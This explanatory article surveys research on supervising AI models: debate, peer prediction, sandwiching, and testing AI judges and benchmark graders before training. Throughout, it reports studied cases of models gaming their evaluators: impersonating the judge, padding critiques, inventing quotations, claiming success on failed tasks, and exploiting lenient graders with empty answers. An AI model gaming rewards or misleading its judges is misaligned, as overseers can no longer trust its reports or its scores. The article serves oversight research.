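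0.75 × 0.95 / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.80

But after a search that does turn up a contradiction, the chance falls to 33 per cent. For wrong answers, confidence should therefore average 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 33, or about 66 per cent, down from 75. People who weigh their evidence correctly lose confidence in wrong answers on average, even if most of their searches find no contradiction. The participants gained confidence, which suggests they gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the model. Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*. The web pages people found may also have contained the same mistakes as the model's answers.

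The participants took some account of the evidence, moving further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The guidance was also poor. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly thought only 39 per cent of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. A stronger model might write better research questions, but its mistakes would also be harder to find.

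Recchia and colleagues did not test full debates, and they stress that one can conclude little about scalable oversight in general from their results. They recommend comparing new methods with open consultancy, since merely trusting the AI was so hard to beat. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), also recommends testing whether extra time helps or hurts evaluators who start with the wrong belief.

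### Debate as a training reward

A method that improves verdicts on ordinary answers may still fail once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of people). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model played the solver and also a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

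When the model trained against the judge alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. Before training was a third complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge became less thorough, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and the judge-only peak.

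The stability is worth more than the two extra points, because developers can't see when true quality peaks on a hard-to-check task.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, although some real errors take longer to explain. They think players will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded for winning, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

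With a weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply helped in this case, raising accuracy nearly to that of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they only measured verdicts on models that had already been trained. Replies may matter more during training, where they reduce the critic's incentive to bluff.

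Wells and colleagues (2026), using easier problems and a smaller model, found that debate training improved accuracy but also that critics increasingly misled the judge. Both studies used mathematics problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that in subjective fields, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one.

### Arguments too long to refute

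Even a capable and honest critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with a hundred steps, one of which is false, and may not know which one. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is wrong but finds every step plausible. If she challenges a step at random, she has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If she says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge has no reason to believe her, because anyone could say the same about a long, sound argument.

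Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed *prover-estimator debate* to solve this. Guan and Hou (2026) describe its steps in *When Debate Fails*. One AI, the *prover*, makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and gains by making good estimates. The prover, which gains by exposing bad estimates, then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can check.

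The estimator does not have to find the flaw. It can give each of the hundred steps a 99 per cent chance of being true, which is exactly the share that are true. The prover cannot profit from challenging a step, because it does not know which estimate is too high. Yet if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the estimator can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

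This solution also makes the estimator doubt an honest prover whose argument is long and delicate. If the estimator gave each step 99.9 per cent instead of 99, the probability of the conclusion would rise from 37 to 90 per cent, but few estimators can tell such probabilities apart. The theory therefore requires *stable* arguments, in which small changes in the estimates hardly affect the conclusion. For example, if three independent sources are each 90 per cent reliable and any one of them would be enough, the conclusion is 99.9 per cent certain, and lowering each source to 89 per cent barely changes that. Some true conclusions may have no stable argument that anyone can find.

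The guarantee also assumes that the prover can break its claim down, in a manageable number of steps, into claims a person can judge correctly. Finally, it assumes that both AIs have learned to play nearly as well as possible against each other. Guan and Hou tested whether training produces such play by training two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to debate questions about long texts, with larger models checking the final claims. Training failed to produce truthful debates, and the models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed nothing useful.

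Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not just the size of the models. They may be right, but their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. The experiment is evidence that the theory's assumptions need testing, but it is weaker evidence that larger models could not meet them.

The debaters' goals also matter. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) models a series of T questions in which one AI proposes answers and another responds. If the responder tries only to limit its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, including saying nothing, because in the worst case the verifier accepts every proposal whatever the responder says, and the responder loses all T rounds. If the responder instead minimises its *regret*, the gap between its losses and those of the best strategy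 in the same situation, silence is a bad choice whenever an objection would have worked. In the paper's example, debate produces many mistakes when the responder limits worst-case losses and few when it minimises regret.

### Shared blind spots

A critic adds little if it misses the same errors as the judge. Suppose each misses 40 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, 16 per cent of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 40 per cent do. Goel and colleagues (2025) reported that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A stronger critic may therefore be less independent of the judge.

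Training can create new mistakes that different AI judges all miss. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers. After training, judges from three families all accepted the model's answers to 255 questions on which they had not all accepted the original model's answer. On 117 of these questions, no judge had accepted the original answer. A panel of different judges would therefore have given false reassurance, because training had produced mistakes that all of them accepted. The effect was weaker when Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers, because it had rejected far more wrong answers from the start.

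Letting several models discuss a question can also make their errors more alike. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), models that read the same arguments give increasingly similar answers, which weakens a majority vote. A standard formula shows by how much. If n voters have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0.5, seven models are worth fewer than two.

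Carro and colleagues also found that, in panels of AI judges made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Panels that mixed several models showed the opposite pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 per cent but did not improve uniform ones. The mixed panels also had varied personal profiles in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of using different models.

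### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* turns agreement between models into a reward without needing a judge who knows the answer. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models, and reports that it measures their answers effectively and resists deception. A third model, which may be weaker, predicts what one model will answer, first without and then with the answer of another. The second answer earns a reward to the extent that it improves the prediction. In a simple version,

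score = log₂(probability with the answer) − log₂(probability without it)

where both probabilities are those that the third model gave to what the first model actually said.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the third model starts at 50 per cent for each, then moves to 80 per cent for whichever answer it reads. If the other model gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, an honest right answer scores 0.28 on average, while an invented wrong one scores −0.92. The third model's probabilities only need to reflect the tendency of models that have looked at the same facts to agree, so it doesn't have to identify the right answer.

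The same arithmetic rewards an error that both models make. Suppose both models learned a popular misconception from their training text, and the other model repeats it 90 per cent of the time. A model that also repeats it scores 0.48 on average, and one that gives the right answer scores −1.12. Training would then remove the correct answer. Peer prediction can distinguish shared information from invention, but not a shared truth from a shared mistake. Models could also learn to coordinate on something irrelevant, such as always choosing the longer option.

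One older variant, which Drazen Prelec named the Bayesian truth serum in 2004, can sometimes reward a correct answer that only a minority gives. Each participant also predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40 per cent of participants give the right answer but the group expected only 20 per cent, those who gave it earn a bonus even though most participants disagreed with them. This works when the people who know the truth also know that others are mistaken. If every model holds the same misconception, there is no informed minority to reward.

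## How can an evaluator be tested before a model is trained against it?

Training can produce mistakes that a whole panel of AI judges accepts, so developers have good reason to look for an evaluator's weaknesses before training starts. The basic method is to give the evaluator answers known to be right or wrong and count its mistakes. The test needs both kinds of answers, because an evaluator that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero.

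If an AI judge accepts 20 of 200 wrong answers, its estimated false positive rate is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If it accepts none of 300 wrong answers, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, but only for answers like those in the test. The questions should also be new to the judge. If they appeared in its training text, it may have memorised the right answers and appear better at checking than it is.

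When a task is hard to check, testers may struggle to find cases with known answers. They can get such cases by planting an error in sound work, setting a task that has no solution, or using questions that experts can answer but the evaluator cannot.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of this last kind in 2021, which became known as *sandwiching*. The model knows more about a subject than the non-experts in the test but less than the experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model, or to judge its answers, without the experts' help. The experts then grade the results. If non-experts with a chatbot answer medical questions nearly as well as doctors, their way of supervising the chatbot worked for those questions.

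Bowman and colleagues tried an early version of this test in 2022, with answer keys in place of the experts. Testers also need to count how many of the model's wrong answers people accepted, because people may score well only by trusting a model that is usually right, as a later experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggested.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Two judges with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,019 attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on computers and phones. Three people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Then 27 AI judges labelled the same attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.3 per cent. But Haiku accepted 13 per cent of the failed attempts and Gemini 26 per cent, while Haiku rejected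 far more of the successful ones. Training against Gemini would reward about twice as many failures as training against Haiku, at least at first.

Accuracy also depends on what is in the test. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 89.7 per cent on the full set but only 69.7 per cent on 284 hard cases, drawn mostly from attempts on which the human labellers had disagreed. About 70 per cent of the hard cases were failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have scored about the same. Opus 4.8 was still much more useful than such a judge, because it recognised about 70 per cent of both the successes and the failures. A developer cannot predict from either accuracy figure how the judge will do on another mix of tasks, but the two error rates show whether it tends to pass failures or fail successes.

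### Judges that rely on the agent's own account

Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by about three to one. Two-thirds of mistakes were unfinished tasks accepted as finished. To find out why, Sun and colleagues changed what the judges saw. By default, a judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Changing the screenshots altered 5 to 7 per cent of verdicts, no more than changed when the same judge was run twice on the same material. Removing the agent's text altered 23 per cent of verdicts.

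The verdicts evidently depended more on what the agent wrote than on what the screen showed. This makes a judge easy to mislead when an agent claims success after a failed attempt, much as the reviewers in Greenblatt's projects accepted misleading write-ups. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone, because they tended to fail on the same attempts.

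The strict labels may make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. An attempt counted as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without obtaining or verifying it on the computer. The judges' instructions included the same rule, but some of the attempts they wrongly accepted may still have given correct answers.

Developers can't just hide the agent's text, because accuracy fell by 7 points on average without it. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead had AI agents write grading programs under the rule that the system's final state overrides the conversation whenever it can settle a question. One banking task required the agent to verify a customer's identity. A grader written without the rule accepted an attempt because the customer had given her date of birth in the conversation, although the database had no record of the check, while a grader written with the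 rule rejected it. The rule works only when a system records what the grader needs to check, so it would help little in grading a market analysis.

### Predicting which flaw training will find

A judge can do well on ordinary answers and still accept nonsense that models rarely write before training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin compared two small AI judges of mathematics answers, one 98 per cent accurate and the other 93 per cent. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the other in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two kinds of empty answer on more than 60 per cent of problems, compared with 13 and 37 per cent for the other.

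Knowing which flaws a judge has does not reveal which one training will find, because a model can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin therefore measure each flaw's *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of answers the model writes per training step, p is the share of them that show the pattern, and f is the share of answers with that pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards the pattern earns per step when training starts.

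Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. One pattern appears in 4 per cent of them and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6.1 accepted answers per step. A second pattern appears in 1 per cent of answers and the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time, for an exposure of 2.3. Although the judge accepts the second pattern at a higher rate, the first should take over sooner in training because it earns more rewards per step. If a pattern takes over after earning about 400 rewards, the first would need roughly 65 steps and the second 174. In practice both would need fewer, because each reward makes the pattern more common.

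The researchers tested the measure with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, seven judges and 14 patterns of answer that contain no real mathematics. Before training, they tested each judge on 471 problems and sampled 4,000 of the model's answers on each set of training problems, about 5 per cent of what one training run produces. The model came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. Ranking the patterns by false positive rate alone identified the first one exploited in 6 runs, and ranking them by frequency alone did so in 2.

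In six further runs, each model had two planted patterns, one that it produced more often and another that the judge accepted more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six. In four runs it was the pattern the model produced more often, and in the other two it was the one the judge accepted more often.

All of the exploitation in the main runs occurred on problems that the model could seldom solve. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a reward counts for more when few answers earn one. In a group of eight where a share q of the answers is accepted, an accepted answer gets a training weight of

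√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

which is 1.9 if q is 20 per cent and 0.7 if it is 64 per cent. These shares are close to the acceptance rates that the researchers measured on hard and easy problems. A developer who tests a judge only on questions that the model already answers well may therefore miss the conditions in which hacking starts.

Fixing only the flaw with the highest exposure may delay exploitation only briefly. When researchers blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited, it began exploiting another one 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in another.

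The evidence comes from one small model, whole-number mathematics problems and patterns that other researchers had already described. The researchers also had to plant these patterns in the model's earlier training. Without this step, the model produced them only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, and none of the three runs led to exploitation. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern later took over, although its exposure before training had seemed too low to matter.

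A similar relationship may hold for much larger models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, an openly available model with about 501 billion parameters. The company forecast how behaviours would spread in reinforcement learning from their frequency beforehand, p, and their advantage in reward over the alternatives, g. In its formula, the log-odds of a behaviour grow at a rate proportional to

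g · p(1 − p)

so a behaviour in 10 per cent of answers at first spreads about nine times as fast as an equally rewarded one in 1 per cent. With one constant fitted on a single run, the method's forecasts of reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. That figure concerns rewards in general, not hacking, but Reflection AI also used the formula to forecast whether particular bad habits would grow or disappear.

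### Testing the graders of benchmarks

The programs that grade benchmark tasks are also evaluators, and testers can examine them in the same way. When a benchmark lists the steps of a correct solution, Zhang and colleagues construct four kinds of attempt. The grading program must pass the reference solution and a harmless variation of it, and must fail an attempt that does nothing and a near miss, such as the reference solution with one step left out.

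An AI auditor read the graders of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult tasks for AI agents, and reported 723 suspected defects. A second AI agent tried to refute each report from the code, and it failed to refute 158. The researchers could run a test attempt for 70 of these. They counted a defect as confirmed only if the real grader passed a wrong solution or failed a right one as predicted, and also gave the reference solution full marks. This left 36 confirmed defects, in 27 of the 82 tasks.

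The true number of faulty tasks may be higher. Another 31 of the 70 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks. Counting every report that survived refutation would raise the number to 62. Most of the surviving reports described graders that were too lenient. One data-processing grader compared only five totals and gave full marks even when a solution assigned every transaction to an unknown customer.

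Zhang and colleagues also found defects in five other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept a near miss; 23 give full marks for doing nothing |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to an incomplete solution |
| MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
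| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 33 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept a defective output |

These figures cannot be used to rank the benchmarks, because some were tested harder than others. On the last two, the researchers made generic changes, such as shortening a file, and did not look for weak points in each grader. A defect means that a model trained on the task could earn a reward for wrong work, but it does not prove that any model's published score was too high.

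Expert review had not removed such defects from older benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 programming tasks from SWE-bench, and 68 per cent were discarded. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the rest, yet a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

At least for now, having an AI write the graders replaces one kind of error with another. The graders that Zhang and colleagues' system wrote for Terminal-Bench accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. In training, a grader this strict would leave much good work unrewarded, though it would reward less bad work than a lenient one.

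### Attacking the evaluator on purpose

Reflection AI used this kind of test to filter Beam's training tasks. For command-line tasks, the company gave an AI agent a list of known reward hacks and had it try to get full marks with a wrong or insufficient solution. The company removed every task where the agent succeeded. For programming tasks, an AI checker wrote down what the task required before it saw the hidden tests. It then tried to write incomplete programs that would pass those tests, using only tricks that the trained model could have discovered for itself.

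Reports, spreadsheets and other office documents are closer to ordinary advice because no program can check whether they are good. For these documents, some attackers saw the rubric and tried to earn credit without doing the work. One AI judge then applied the rubric, and another judged whether the document achieved its purpose. If the judges disagreed, the rubric was probably incomplete or easy to exploit, although the second judge can also be wrong.

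Reflection AI describes these filters but does not compare models trained with and without them, so it is unclear how much hacking they prevented. Strict filtering may also leave the model with less practice at tasks where quality is hardest to specify, since those are probably often the tasks that an attacker beats.

A faulty rubric can sometimes be repaired instead. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates attack and repair. An AI attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, and a separate judge confirms the fault. A third AI then revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit, and a fourth checks that the valid criteria remain. For example, a rubric that asks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full credit to an answer that also places Paris in Asia, so the repaired rubric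 checks the continent too. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that an AI wrote directly from the question favoured the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time, those from the best competing method 74.0 per cent and those from RubricArmor 77.1 per cent. A tie counted as half right, so random scoring would get 50 per cent.

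The improvement depended on real examples of bad answers. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible faults and 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The rubrics hardly grew longer (on one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7), so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

In 13 of 15 comparisons, models trained on the repaired rubrics also did better than models trained on rubrics written by other methods. On a test that adjusts for answer length, the smallest model's win rate was 24.3 per cent with RubricArmor, 22.8 with the best competitor and 15.6 before training. For the strongest of the three models, the lead over the best competitor was only 0.3 points. All three models were small, and an AI judge scored the results. The gains after adjusting for length suggest that the models padded their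 answers less, but the researchers did not measure reward hacking directly.

### Errors that appear only during training

All of these tests use errors that someone planted or searched for, and training may produce different ones. The probe that detected a sleeper agent's planted flaws did little better than chance at detecting wrong programs that arose in ordinary training.

Rare errors are particularly easy to miss. If one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the judge, a test of 1,000 answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. One of Lyu, Zhao and Qin's training runs produces 76,800 answers, so the trick would appear about eight times even if training did nothing to encourage it. An attacker that searches for such tricks can find some of them sooner, but only those its search covers.

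A judge's false positive rate can also rise without any change in the judge, because training can change which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of wrong answers with a certain pattern and 5 per cent of the rest. If 1 per cent of the model's wrong answers have the pattern, the judge accepts about 6 per cent of all wrong answers. If training raises that share to half, the judge accepts 47.5 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues saw undeserved credits become more common in this way while training models on rubrics.

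Developers therefore need to repeat the tests on answers from the model as it changes. They can regularly have experts check a random sample of its current answers, then recalculate the false positive rate and each known flaw's exposure. Reflection AI did something similar, though with AI judges. It gave zero reward when a judge detected hacking during training, looked for new tricks in the recorded work, and withdrew faulty tasks until it had repaired them. Each round of testing also needs new answers, because a judge that developers have corrected on one set of errors will look better on that set than on others.
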